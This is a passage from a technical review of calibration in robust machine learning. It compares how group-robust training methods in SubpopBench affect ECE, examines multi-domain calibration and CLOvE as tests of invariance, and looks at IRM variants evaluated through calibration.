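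Results on the other datasets agree with two more predictions based on the loss functions. Focal loss has a higher ECE than ERM on all four medical datasets and a lower one on the other eight. The largest increase is on CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays from two hospitals, where ECE rises from 0.3 with ERM to 11.5 with focal loss. ERM has almost no overconfidence there for focal loss to offset. CVaR can pull a model towards giving every label the same probability, and it seems to have done so on MultiNLI, a text task with three labels. The model is right 75.1% of the time and has an ECE of 41.4, so its average confidence is about 34%, barely above the minimum of one third.

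### Which probability the ECE uses

Yang and colleagues describe the usual ECE, which uses the probability of the predicted label. On datasets with two labels, however, their numbers fit the version that uses the probability of one fixed label.

The clearest sign comes from CheXpert, another set of chest X-rays, in which about 10% of the images have the rarer label. The CVaR model has an accuracy of 66.2% in one setting and 73.7% in another, but its ECE is 40.4 in both. If the model's outputs are all near 0.5, the usual ECE would be roughly 16 in the first setting and 24 in the second. The fixed-label version would be about 40 in both, because the rarer label's predicted probability of 0.5 is 0.40 above its actual frequency, regardless of which label the model predicts.

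DFR shows the same pattern on MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict from hospital notes whether a patient will die. Its accuracy averages 43.1% and varies by 19.8 points between seeds, while its ECE is 40.1 and varies by only 0.3. This is an inference from the tables that could be checked against the code.

The two versions give different results when a model overestimates the probability of one label. Suppose a model gives half of its images a probability of 0.8 for "blond", and 60% of them are blond. It gives the other half 0.2, and none of them are blond. It predicts "blond" for the first half and "not blond" for the second, always with 80% confidence, and is right on 60% of the first half and all of the second. The usual ECE puts all the images in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 80%, so it is 0. The fixed-label version puts the halves in separate bins, and in each the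 predicted probability of "blond" is 20 points too high, so it is 20.

The fixed-label ECE is never lower than the usual ECE when the bins are symmetric around 0.5. The increases on CelebA might therefore have looked smaller with the usual ECE, and the SubpopBench values for two-label datasets are not directly comparable with those from papers that use the usual version. ImageNetBG has nine labels, so this problem does not affect it. The fixed-label version does, however, have the advantage of fully measuring the tilt that reweighting causes.

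### When nobody knows the groups

In the third setting, group labels are missing from both the training and the validation data, so methods that need groups use the classes instead. On Waterbirds, Group DRO therefore minimises the worse of two losses, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, and receives no information about the background. Reweighting and resampling balance only the classes. Yang and colleagues select models by worst-class accuracy on validation data, and leave out IRM because it cannot run without group information.

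| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ImageNetBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 12.9 | 57.6 / 2.9 | 82.1 / 6.1 | 76.8 / 5.1 |
| Reweighting | 71.9 / 10.8 | 69.6 / 4.6 | 83.1 / 5.8 | 76.8 / 5.1 |
| Resampling | 70.0 / 11.3 | 74.1 / 4.8 | 81.0 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.4 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 / 10.5 | 68.3 / 4.1 | 83.1 / 5.5 | 76.4 / 5.1 |
| CVaR | 75.5 / 8.3 | 60.2 / 3.1 | 83.5 / 13.0 | 74.8 / 5.6 |
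| Focal loss | 71.6 / 6.9 | 56.9 / 3.1 | 81.0 / 4.9 | 71.9 / 2.8 |
| JTT | 71.2 / 9.2 | 48.3 / 1.3 | 82.6 / 7.2 | 77.0 / 3.7 |
| DFR | 89.0 / 6.9 | 73.7 / 14.8 | 81.4 / 3.2 | 74.4 / 8.9 |

Without group labels, reweighting, resampling and Group DRO all produce models closer to ERM, which worsens calibration on Waterbirds and improves it on CelebA, the two main datasets. For reweighting, ECE rises from 7.0 to 10.8 on Waterbirds and falls from 7.9 to 4.6 on CelebA.

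The second setting helps to separate the effect of training from that of selection. Training uses only the classes, as in the third setting, but the validation data have group labels, so the choice of model can take the worst group into account. On CelebA, this gives:

| Method | Groups known throughout | Groups known in validation only | Groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 89.7 / 7.9 | 81.5 / 7.8 | 69.6 / 4.6 |
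| Resampling | 87.4 / 7.4 | 82.2 / 7.4 | 74.1 / 4.8 |
| Group DRO | 89.0 / 8.0 | 78.5 / 7.4 | 68.3 / 4.1 |
| DFR | 90.4 / 8.9 | 86.3 / 14.1 | 73.7 / 14.8 |

On CelebA, nearly all of the change in ECE for the first three methods comes from the last step, where only the selection rule differs. Class-based Group DRO has an ECE of 7.4 or 4.1 depending on the rule used to choose the hyperparameters and stopping point. A comparison of training losses on CelebA is therefore largely a comparison of selection rules. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the three methods have almost the same results in the second and third settings and do better only in the first, with group-based training and selection on the test set.

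DFR keeps its high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels because it retrains its last layer on validation images. In those images the background is unrelated to the kind of bird, so balancing the classes is enough. In the CelebA validation set, the class and the spurious attribute are correlated, and DFR's worst-group accuracy drops from 90.4% to 73.7% without group labels.

The ECE of DFR on CelebA rises to 14.8%, although its error rate on the test images is only 6.4%. An ECE above the error rate means the model must be underconfident on many images. A likely cause is the penalty on the weights of the retrained layer, which keeps the logits small. If so, the increase has little to do with gender or hair colour, and temperature scaling should remove much of it. CVaR on MetaShift also has an ECE above its error rate (13.0% against 8.8%), but its ECE varies by 5.9 points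 between seeds.

### One ECE for the whole test set

Yang and colleagues report a single ECE per model and label it "overall" ECE in one table, so they almost certainly computed it over the whole test set. An ECE computed this way can hide poor calibration in a small group. On CelebA without group labels, JTT has the lowest ECE in the benchmark, 1.3, but also the lowest worst-group accuracy, 48.3%. If the worst group is blond men, who make up about 1% of the images, JTT's confidence scores for them could all be off by 50 points and add only about half a point to the overall ECE.

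The same limit applies to the methods that look bad on CelebA. Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0% and ECE from 3.3 to 8.0, but the ECE mostly reflects people other than blond men. Calibration on blond men could have improved or worsened. On Waterbirds, an ECE for each background would have shown whether the robust models are better calibrated on land, where waterbirds were rare in training.

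### The claimed trade-off

Yang and colleagues argue against judging models by worst-group accuracy alone. They plot it against other measures and find that worst-case precision, the lowest precision of any class, tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises. They report a clear negative correlation for ECE as well, and take both results as evidence of a fundamental trade-off.

The argument makes sense for precision, but it has the sign wrong for ECE, since a lower ECE is better. If ECE really fell as worst-group accuracy rose, calibration and worst-group accuracy would improve together.

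Their tables support neither reading in general. Across the 19 methods with results in the first setting, the correlation between worst-group accuracy and ECE on Waterbirds is −0.67, so the more robust models tend to be better calibrated. On CelebA it is +0.81, so they tend to be worse calibrated, but this leaves out two methods whose ECE of about 28 would dominate the calculation. Including them brings the correlation close to zero. These figures use only the selected model for each method, whereas the plots may include many more.

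On CelebA, raising worst-group accuracy worsens both precision and ECE, for the same reason. Group DRO predicts "blond" more often, so it finds more of the blond men, but precision for that label falls from 76.4% to 61.5% and the label's predicted probabilities become too high. On Waterbirds, the lowest per-class precision rises from 60.7% for ERM to 77.5% for both reweighting and DFR, and worst-group accuracy also rises.

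Yang and colleagues also compared 14 rules for deciding when to stop training, including stopping at the lowest ECE. The rules used validation data without group labels, and each was judged by how much worst-group accuracy it lost compared with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lost 2.4 points on average over the 12 datasets. Stopping at the lowest ECE lost 17.9 points, more than any other rule. Its loss was 11.0 points on Waterbirds, 20.5 on CelebA and 20.9 on MetaShift.

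A probable reason is that a barely trained network can have a low ECE even when its answers are uninformative. Rules based on NLL and the Brier score, which penalise such answers, lost fewer points on average (9.8 and 11.5), although the Brier figure covers only the datasets with two labels. Both still did much worse than the rule based on worst-class accuracy, because they average over all images, so rare groups contribute little.

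## Calibration in every environment as a test of invariance

Wald and colleagues use calibration to test whether a model relies on a spurious cue. In their example, a classifier predicts illness from patient data. Suppose that among patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of being ill, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of these patients, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But the features behind a prediction of 90% evidently relate to illness differently at the two hospitals. Some may reflect local habits that a third hospital may not share, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

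### The link between calibration and invariance

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a two-label classifier gives to label 1, and let $Y$ be the true label, 0 or 1. Wald and colleagues call the classifier invariant if, for any two training environments $e$ and $e'$ and every output $\alpha$ that occurs in both,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha, e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha, e']$$

Multi-domain calibration is stricter, because both sides must also equal $\alpha$. Their lemma connects the two in both directions:

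- A classifier that is calibrated in every training environment is invariant, since both sides equal $\alpha$ and therefore each other.
- If a classifier is invariant, a single function $g$ applied to its outputs makes it calibrated in every training environment, without raising its mean squared error in any of them. The function replaces each output with the frequency of label 1 at that output. This frequency is the same in every environment, so one function works for all.

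The second part allows an invariant classifier to be miscalibrated. A classifier that uses only an animal's shape, is right 90% of the time in every country and always predicts with 99% confidence is invariant, but its ECE is 0.09 everywhere. The lemma also does not imply that training for robustness produces calibration. Group DRO need not produce an invariant model, so its higher ECE on CelebA does not contradict Wald and colleagues.

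A classifier can also fail this test without relying on a spurious cue. Suppose a genuine symptom is 81 times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones at two hospitals, but 10% of patients are ill at the first and 20% at the second. A patient with the symptom then has a 90% chance of being ill at the first hospital and a 95% chance at the second. A classifier that uses only this symptom gives patients who have it the same probability at both hospitals, so it cannot be calibrated at both. Wald and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the environment has no direct effect on the label and that there are no hidden variables.

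### The theorem for Gaussian data

Passing the test in a few hospitals does not guarantee that a classifier would pass it elsewhere. Wald and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a simple kind of data, under these assumptions:

- Label 1 is equally common in every environment.
- Given the label, the features follow a Gaussian distribution. The invariant features have the same distribution everywhere, while the means and covariances of the $d$ spurious features vary by environment. The two sets are independent given the label.
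- The classifier is linear: it computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability with an invertible function, such as the sigmoid.
- There are more than $2d$ training environments, and they are in general position, which excludes special coincidences between them. Environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one.
- The amount of data is unlimited.

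If the classifier is calibrated in every training environment, its weights on all the spurious features are zero, so it is also calibrated in every new environment of this kind.

The proof looks at the weighted sum $s$ before it becomes a probability:

1. In environment $i$, $s$ is Gaussian for each label. Call the distance between the two means $m_i$ and the shared variance $v_i$.
2. The true log-odds of label 1 given $s$ are then a constant plus $s \cdot m_i / v_i$.
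3. A calibrated classifier gives the same probability whenever $s$ is the same, so the slope $m_i / v_i$ must be the same number $t$ in every environment.
4. Write $w$ for the spurious weights, $\mu_i$ for the distance between the class means of the spurious features and $\Sigma_i$ for their covariance. Moving the invariant features to one side gives $w^\top \mu_i - t \, w^\top \Sigma_i w = c$, with the same constant $c$ for every environment.
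5. Each environment adds an equation about the same weights. With more than $2d$ environments in general position, only $w = 0$ satisfies them all.

With one spurious feature, the equations can be shown on a graph where each environment is a point, with the feature's variance on one axis and the distance between its class means on the other. A classifier can use the feature and stay calibrated in every environment only if all the points lie on one line. This is always true of two points, but a third is usually not on the line through the first two.

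In a simple example, the labels are equally common and the one invariant feature has variance 1 and class means 1 apart. The spurious feature has variance 1 and means 1 apart in the first environment, and variance 2 and means 2 apart in the second. A classifier that gives both features a weight of 1 is perfectly calibrated in both environments, with accuracies of 76% and 81%. In a new environment that matches the second except that the spurious feature's direction is reversed, the classifier's accuracy drops to 39%, whereas the invariant feature alone would give 69%. A third training environment, with variance 1 and means 2 apart for the spurious feature, would have revealed the classifier's reliance on that feature, because the classifier would be miscalibrated there.

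In the special case where the spurious features are uncorrelated and equally variable within each environment, $d + 2$ environments are enough, one more than IRM needs. Even that number is hard to reach for photographs, because a background can affect hundreds of a network's internal features, while image datasets often have only a handful of environments. Wald and colleagues describe the theorem as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

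### Where IRMv1 goes wrong

Full calibration also succeeds in the shape and colour example from Kamath and colleagues, where the IRMv1 scale condition favours a bad solution. In training, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and colour does so 80% or 75% of the time, depending on the environment. A short derivation that Léon Bottou sent to Kamath and colleagues explains why the IRMv1 condition fails.

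Code both features and the label as $+1$ or $-1$, use squared loss, and let the model output $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with shape first and colour second. Let $a$ be the correlation between shape and label, here 0.8, and $b_i$ the correlation between colour and label in environment $i$. The scale condition is

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 a b_i = w_1 a + w_2 b_i$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other gives $2 w_1 w_2 a = w_2$. Either $w_2$ is zero and the model ignores colour, or

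$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

These weights do not depend on the strength of the colour cue, so a model that uses them satisfies the condition in every environment, and adding environments cannot rule it out. Such solutions exist when shape matches the label more than about 85% of the time. If colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in each training environment, the solution with positive $w_2$ also has a lower training loss than the correct one, so IRMv1 with a very strong penalty yields that solution.

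Calibration excludes it. When shape and colour agree, the label they indicate is right 97.3% of the time in the first environment and 96.4% in the second. When they disagree, shape is right 69% and 75% of the time. No fixed outputs can match both environments, so a model whose confidence depends on colour must be miscalibrated in at least one. These are the ECE values that follow for the three solutions:

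| Solution | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.30 |
| Original IRM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale condition only | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.37 |

The ranking in training matches the ranking in the new environment, but ERM's calibration error in training is hard to distinguish from noise. With 1,000 validation images per environment, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model a measured ECE of about 0.01, as high as ERM's true ECE.

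### Three procedures

Wald and colleagues propose three ways to use multi-domain calibration in practice.

**Model selection** starts from a set of trained models. The user sets a minimum accuracy on validation data from the training environments, then picks the model that meets it with the lowest average ECE across those environments. Before measuring ECE, Wald and colleagues recalibrate each model, for example with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from the model's outputs to probabilities. They call this step crucial because a badly calibrated model may need only a simple correction. The calibration error left after recalibration on the pooled data is largely disagreement between environments.

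**Robust isotonic regression** adjusts a trained model. Ordinary isotonic regression pools the environments and minimises the squared error. The robust version minimises the error in the worst environment:

$$\min_{z} \max_{e} \frac{1}{N_e} \sum_{i=1}^{N_e} \bigl( z(f_{e,i}) - y_{e,i} \bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is the non-decreasing function, and $f_{e,i}$ and $y_{e,i}$ are the output and label for the $i$-th of the $N_e$ examples in environment $e$. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. However, squared error is also high when images are hard to classify, so the environment with the highest error may not be the worst calibrated.

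**CLOvE**, short for Calibration Loss Over Environments, adds a calibration penalty to the training loss. It builds on a measure from Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018) that, unlike ECE, has no bins and is easy to optimise. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence on example $i$, and $c_i$ be 1 if its prediction is right and 0 if not. For an environment with $m$ examples, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i,j} (c_i - p_i)(c_j - p_j) \, k(p_i, p_j), \qquad k(p, p') = e^{-2.5 (p - p')^2}$$

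CLOvE sums these penalties over the environments and multiplies the total by a strength $\lambda$. The kernel $k$ is largest for pairs with similar confidence. If the model is overconfident throughout a confidence range, the products for pairs in that range are positive on average and the penalty grows. With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the model is calibrated.

The earlier model, which was overconfident at 70% and underconfident at 90% and so incurred no IRMv1 penalty, has a kernel penalty of about 0.002. That is only a quarter of the penalty for a model with the same ECE that is overconfident throughout, because the kernel is so broad that opposite errors partly cancel. Noise also raises the penalty, so even a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence has an average penalty of 0.0025 on a batch of 64 images.

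### Results on coloured digits

Colored MNIST is an image version of the example with shape and colour. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit is red or green. In the standard version, the digit's group matches the label 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

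Wald and colleagues trained 100 models each with ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, varying the settings. Accuracy in the test environment had a correlation of −0.92 with average ECE in the training environments and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty. Choosing the model with the best validation accuracy gave 85.4% accuracy in the training environments and 11.0% in the test environment. Choosing by ECE, with the required minimum accuracy set below 75%, gave 65.0% accuracy in the test environment.

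A model that ignores colour can be right at most 75% of the time, so a minimum accuracy above 75% excludes it. Test accuracy dropped sharply when the minimum was set that high. The researchers knew the limit because they had built the dataset. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows how accurate a model could be without the spurious cue.

Differences in method may explain why this result seems to conflict with SubpopBench, where stopping training at the lowest ECE worked badly. Yang and colleagues computed ECE without regard to groups and set no minimum accuracy, whereas Wald and colleagues compared calibration across environments and excluded inaccurate models.

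They also tested CLOvE in a version of the IRMv1 failure case with the roles of digit and colour swapped. Colour matched the label 95% of the time in every environment, while the digit matched it 90% and 80% of the time in the training environments and 10% in the test environment. Most CLOvE models came close to the NLL of the best invariant classifier. The IRMv1 models varied more, and the one that best met the IRMv1 training objective ended up near the false solution. CLOvE had more trouble when the digit was the invariant feature instead, because the network misread digits about as often as the digit disagreed with the label, which was 5% of the time.

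In the original failure case, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM in a real network, although the theory predicts it would do worse. In the standard version of Colored MNIST, both IRMv1 and CLOvE can find nearly invariant models, and IRMv1 found more of them.

### Results on tissue and satellite images

WILDS is a collection of datasets with environments from real life. Two of those that Wald and colleagues used are image classification tasks:

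- **Camelyon17** asks whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The training and validation images come from four hospitals, and the test images from a fifth, which looks the most different.
- **FMoW** asks which of 62 uses a building or piece of land has in a satellite image. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions.

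Besides ERM and IRM, they started from DeepCORAL, a method that penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of a network's features. They applied CLOvE as fine-tuning, by training a small new network on top of the old one's features. Each cell shows average accuracy over four runs, in percent:

| Dataset and original training | Original | Pooled isotonic regression | Robust isotonic regression | CLOvE |
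|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, ERM | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Camelyon17, DeepCORAL | 72.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Camelyon17, IRM | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| FMoW, ERM | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| FMoW, DeepCORAL | 31.7 | 31.8 | 33.9 | 40.1 |
| FMoW, IRM | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 42.2 |

CLOvE has the highest accuracy in every row. On FMoW, it gains 8 to 12 points over the original models, far more than the variation between runs, which is below 2 points. The Camelyon17 results are less certain, because the accuracy of the original ERM models has a standard deviation of 14.4 points.

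It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from calibration across environments. With two labels, isotonic regression never reverses the ranking of two images, so apart from ties it can change accuracy only by moving the cutoff between the labels. On Camelyon17, the pooled version, which ignores the hospitals, does practically as well as the robust one, so the 4.5 points that ERM gains from either version are weak evidence about spurious cues. On FMoW, knowing the environments does seem to help, since the robust version is 2 to 4 points better than the pooled one.

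CLOvE also has the advantage of extra data over the original models, since Wald and colleagues fitted all three corrections on validation images that the original networks had not trained on. No column shows a network fine-tuned on those images with ordinary cross-entropy. That comparison matters because DFR, which also retrains on held-out images but has no calibration penalty, greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in SubpopBench.

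The evidence on calibration itself is weaker. The tables report accuracy but not ECE before and after each correction. A plot for Camelyon17 shows that models with a lower average ECE at the training hospitals tend to be more accurate at the new one. This supports ECE as a predictor of accuracy, but does not show whether a confidence of 90% can be trusted at the new hospital.

### Where the argument breaks down

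A model that ignores the image and always predicts the label's overall frequency is calibrated in every environment where that frequency is the same. Such a model is invariant but useless, so CLOvE needs the ordinary loss alongside its penalty. Even then, too large a $\lambda$ could push the model towards a constant prediction. IRMv1 has this problem too. On two versions of Colored MNIST, Huh and Baidya got a test loss of 0.69 with one way of applying the IRMv1 penalty, the same loss that a constant prediction of 0.5 gives. Kamath and colleagues shifted the cue frequencies in three training environments by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might, and the solution that met the scale condition exactly changed from the correct model to the constant one.

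The choice of environments can also make the test meaningless. Splitting Waterbirds by background, for example, makes a background-only classifier perfectly calibrated in both environments. The classifier never gives the same output in both, so there is no shared output at which to check for invariance. The environments have to differ in how strongly the cue predicts the label.

A flexible network can satisfy even that condition while relying on a spurious feature, if it can tell the environments apart. In the cow and camel example, it might recognise the country from the landscape and report 80% for a cow on grass in one country and 90% in the other. It would be calibrated in both while relying entirely on the background. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) constructs a related failure for IRM. Its non-linear model matches the best invariant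 predictor on nearly all the training data and the ERM solution everywhere else. The model's IRM penalty is tiny, but it performs like ERM in environments far from the training ones. Measuring calibration in the training environments would not reveal the problem either, because the model's calibration error in each is at most twice the small share of examples on which it departs from the invariant predictor.

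CLOvE also has difficulty with large networks that memorise their training images, because its penalty on those images is almost zero whatever cues the networks use. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a simple setting, no classifier that fits all its training data, even by a tiny margin, can satisfy this kind of invariance. It also gives an algorithm that avoids a perfect fit and provably finds an invariant classifier, and checks these results on simulated data and Waterbirds.

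A model that is calibrated in every environment can still stop being useful in some of them. Kamath and colleagues describe two cues, either of which can produce a model that is calibrated everywhere. The second cue gives a lower loss in all the training environments, so a learner would use it. In the most extreme new environments, that cue is almost always absent, and the model does hardly better than a constant prediction.

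*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the lemma to models that are only approximately calibrated. It pools the environments and weights each example by how much more likely it is in one environment than in the pooled data. If the weighted calibration error is typically 0.01 for every environment, no adjustment of the model's outputs can reduce its mean squared error in any of them by more than 0.02. The guarantee covers the environments in the analysis, not arbitrary new ones.

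Wu and colleagues also tested CLOvE on two regression tasks. In PovertyMap, models estimate wealth from satellite images of African countries, and the score is the correlation between estimates and true values in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. When they chose the settings with validation data from countries outside the training set, CLOvE scored 0.51 and ERM 0.49. When they used only the training environments, CLOvE fell to 0.46 or 0.42, depending on the selection rule, while ERM stayed at 0.48. The error margins are wide, at 0.06 to 0.13. In the other task, predicting income from census data, CLOvE's score barely fell when the settings were chosen without target data, and it beat ERM. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop on PovertyMap to $\lambda$, whose best value depends on how the new environment differs from the old ones.

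## Versions of invariant risk minimisation compared by calibration

If full invariance and calibration in every environment go together, calibration might show how well a practical version of IRM approximates the original. Kotaro Yoshida and Hiroki Naganuma apply this idea to ERM and five versions of IRM in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*. They measure ECE in an environment not used in training, and how much ECE varies between environments. IB-IRM, one of the five versions, does best on average. On images with a misleading colour cue, however, the low ECE of the IRM versions seems to come largely from models that are unsure about every image.

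### The five versions

Each version simplifies the original two-level IRM problem differently:

- **IRMv1** replaces the inner level with its penalty on the scale of the outputs.
- **IB-IRM**, or information bottleneck IRM, adds a penalty on the variance of the network's internal features. This makes the network keep less information about each image, ideally by dropping the spurious part.
- **BIRM**, or Bayesian IRM, computes the IRMv1 penalty from several randomly perturbed copies of the parameters, to reduce overfitting when data are scarce.
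- **IRM Game** gives each training environment its own classifier and predicts with their average. Each classifier tries to make that average as good as possible in its own environment, until none can improve alone.
- **PAIR**, or Pareto IRM, treats the ordinary loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the loss between environments as three goals. It looks for a solution where no goal can improve without another getting worse.

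### Datasets and selection

Yoshida and Naganuma used three datasets besides Colored MNIST. In Rotated MNIST, the training digits are turned by 15 to 75 degrees and the test digits are upright. PACS has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object. The models trained on its cartoons, photographs and sketches and were tested on its paintings. VLCS has 10,729 photographs in five categories from four collections, one of which was used for testing. Only Colored MNIST has a cue whose link to the label reverses between training and testing. In the other three, the look of the images changes, so good calibration there is only indirect evidence about spurious cues.

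They tried four learning rates and penalty strengths from 1 to 10,000. On Colored MNIST, they chose the settings by accuracy in the test environment, because models that did better there did worse in training. On the other datasets, they used validation accuracy in the training environments. They also stopped training once validation accuracy reached a threshold set to give the methods similar test accuracies. This makes the calibration results easier to compare, but choosing the threshold this way uses the test environment.

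### Results in the unseen environment

Each cell gives accuracy in the unseen environment, ECE in that environment and the variance of ECE across all environments. The first two are in percent, and all three are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.3 / 5.0 / 2.2 | 73.8 / 13.1 / 19.9 | 70.0 / 12.6 / 18.0 | 77.4 / 10.2 / 13.3 |
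| IRMv1 | 89.7 / 5.7 / 3.6 | 76.9 / 13.0 / 23.6 | 67.7 / 22.8 / 66.0 | 78.1 / 13.8 / 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 85.4 / 2.4 / 0.2 | 75.5 / 12.0 / 22.1 | 69.5 / 8.0 / 5.8 | 76.8 / 7.5 / 9.4 |
| BIRM | 87.6 / 4.5 / 1.9 | 67.2 / 18.6 / 45.8 | 70.2 / 9.9 / 12.8 | 75.0 / 11.0 / 20.2 |
| IRM Game | 87.8 / 6.7 / 4.4 | 72.7 / 12.2 / 16.7 | 69.5 / 8.8 / 6.5 | 76.7 / 9.2 / 9.2 |
| PAIR | 82.7 / 9.6 / 11.2 | 76.0 / 7.0 / 6.2 | 67.9 / 17.8 / 33.5 | 75.5 / 11.5 / 17.0 |

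IB-IRM has the lowest average ECE. IRMv1 is the most accurate on average but the worst calibrated. IB-IRM's advantage over ERM comes from Rotated MNIST and VLCS. On PACS, their ECEs differ by about one point, which is less than the 5.2 points by which ERM's ECE varies between seeds. PAIR is the best calibrated on PACS and the worst on Rotated MNIST.

According to the paper, IB-IRM also has the most even calibration across environments. This is true on average for NLL and for ECE with equal-mass bins, but for ordinary ECE, IRM Game has a slightly lower average variance. On PACS, IB-IRM's ECE varies more between environments than ERM's.

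The variance adds little to what the ECE in the unseen environment already shows. On Rotated MNIST and VLCS, the two measures rank the six methods in the same order. This is expected if every model is fairly well calibrated in its training environments, because the variance then depends mainly on how much higher the ECE is in the unseen environment. The paper plots the ECE for the training environments but doesn't list the values, though the table allows a rough estimate. If each method had the same ECE in all its training environments, that ECE would be about 1% on Rotated MNIST and between 1% and 7% on PACS and VLCS.

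Yoshida and Naganuma give two explanations for IB-IRM's results. The first is that the extra penalty keeps the network simple, which prevents it from fitting the training labels with near-certainty. The second is that the penalty encourages the network to discard spurious features. On Colored MNIST, strengthening the penalty improved both accuracy and calibration in the unseen environment. But any method that restrains overconfidence could improve calibration in the first way, whether or not the model became more invariant. If the first explanation accounts for most of the improvement, calibration is a poor measure of invariance.

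### From even calibration to invariance

Two environments can have the same ECE even if the same confidence corresponds to different accuracies in each. Suppose a model gives half of its predictions 70% confidence and the other half 90%. In one environment these predictions are right 60% and 90% of the time, and in the other 70% and 80%. The ECE is 5% in both, so its variance across environments is zero, but the model is not invariant.

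Yoshida and Naganuma also observe that models had similar calibration in the training and unseen environments only when they were well calibrated in both. They conclude that calibration across environments is, in practice, necessary for invariance as well as sufficient. A simpler explanation is that networks usually have a low ECE in their training environments, so the ECE in a new environment can only be similar if it is low too.

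A model can also be evenly calibrated because it is equally unsure everywhere. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved 51 checkpoints during each training run on OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects in several visual styles, and picked the one with the lowest ECE in the training environments. In 94.4% of the runs, this was the model before any training on the task. The selected models averaged 2.55% accuracy in the unseen environment.

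The results for IB-IRM rule out this extreme on the three datasets in the table. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so on Rotated MNIST it must be between 83% and 88%, compared with 10% for a model that gives all ten digits the same probability. The NLL also shows that IB-IRM does not simply report its average accuracy as its confidence every time. If it did, and divided the remaining probability evenly among the other labels, its NLL would be at least 0.74 on Rotated MNIST, 1.00 on PACS and 1.04 on VLCS. The actual values are 0.48, 0.87 and 0.88. (On Rotated MNIST, ERM has a lower NLL still, at 0.41, despite its higher ECE.)

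The results are different on Colored MNIST, for which an earlier version of the paper plots accuracy against ECE in the unseen environment. The plot includes a line for models that give every image 50% confidence, and IRMv1, IB-IRM and BIRM, which had relatively high accuracy, lie close to it. Yoshida and Naganuma comment there that these models rely less on colour by making their predictions more ambiguous. This agrees with the theory, since a strong IRMv1 penalty can hold outputs near 0.5. It would also explain why ECE fell as they strengthened the penalty, because a model that is often wrong in the new environment is better calibrated if it is less confident.

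### A follow-up on coloured images

The results in a later paper, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025), follow the same pattern. Yoshida and Slavakis trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS and Colored FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits. They left out IB-IRM, so they did not retest the main finding of the 2024 paper. They added BLO, a version from *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). BLO treats IRM Game as a two-level problem where the environments' classifiers have to agree.

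They also proposed two variants of the IRMv1 penalty. They proved that if the training loss is low enough, the original penalty must be low too, whichever features the network uses. Both variants compute the penalty for each example and then compare the environments. One gives extra weight to the environment with the highest penalty, and the other also penalises the variance between environments. Each table cell gives accuracy and ECE in the unseen environment, in percent.

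| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 / 57.9 | 28.4 / 54.4 | 76.7 / 12.8 | 57.7 / 22.1 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 / 10.4 | 74.3 / 17.8 | 75.5 / 14.7 | 58.4 / 22.8 |
| IRMv1, worst environment | 66.8 / 10.5 | 73.5 / 13.8 | 72.7 / 16.6 | 59.0 / 19.8 |
| IRMv1, variance | 68.1 / 10.5 | 74.8 / 17.9 | 75.9 / 12.9 | 58.4 / 23.0 |
| BIRM | 66.5 / 10.1 | 75.5 / 19.6 | 76.3 / 12.9 | 56.7 / 22.8 |
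| BLO | 67.2 / 13.7 | 67.3 / 10.4 | 71.3 / 18.4 | 51.2 / 17.8 |

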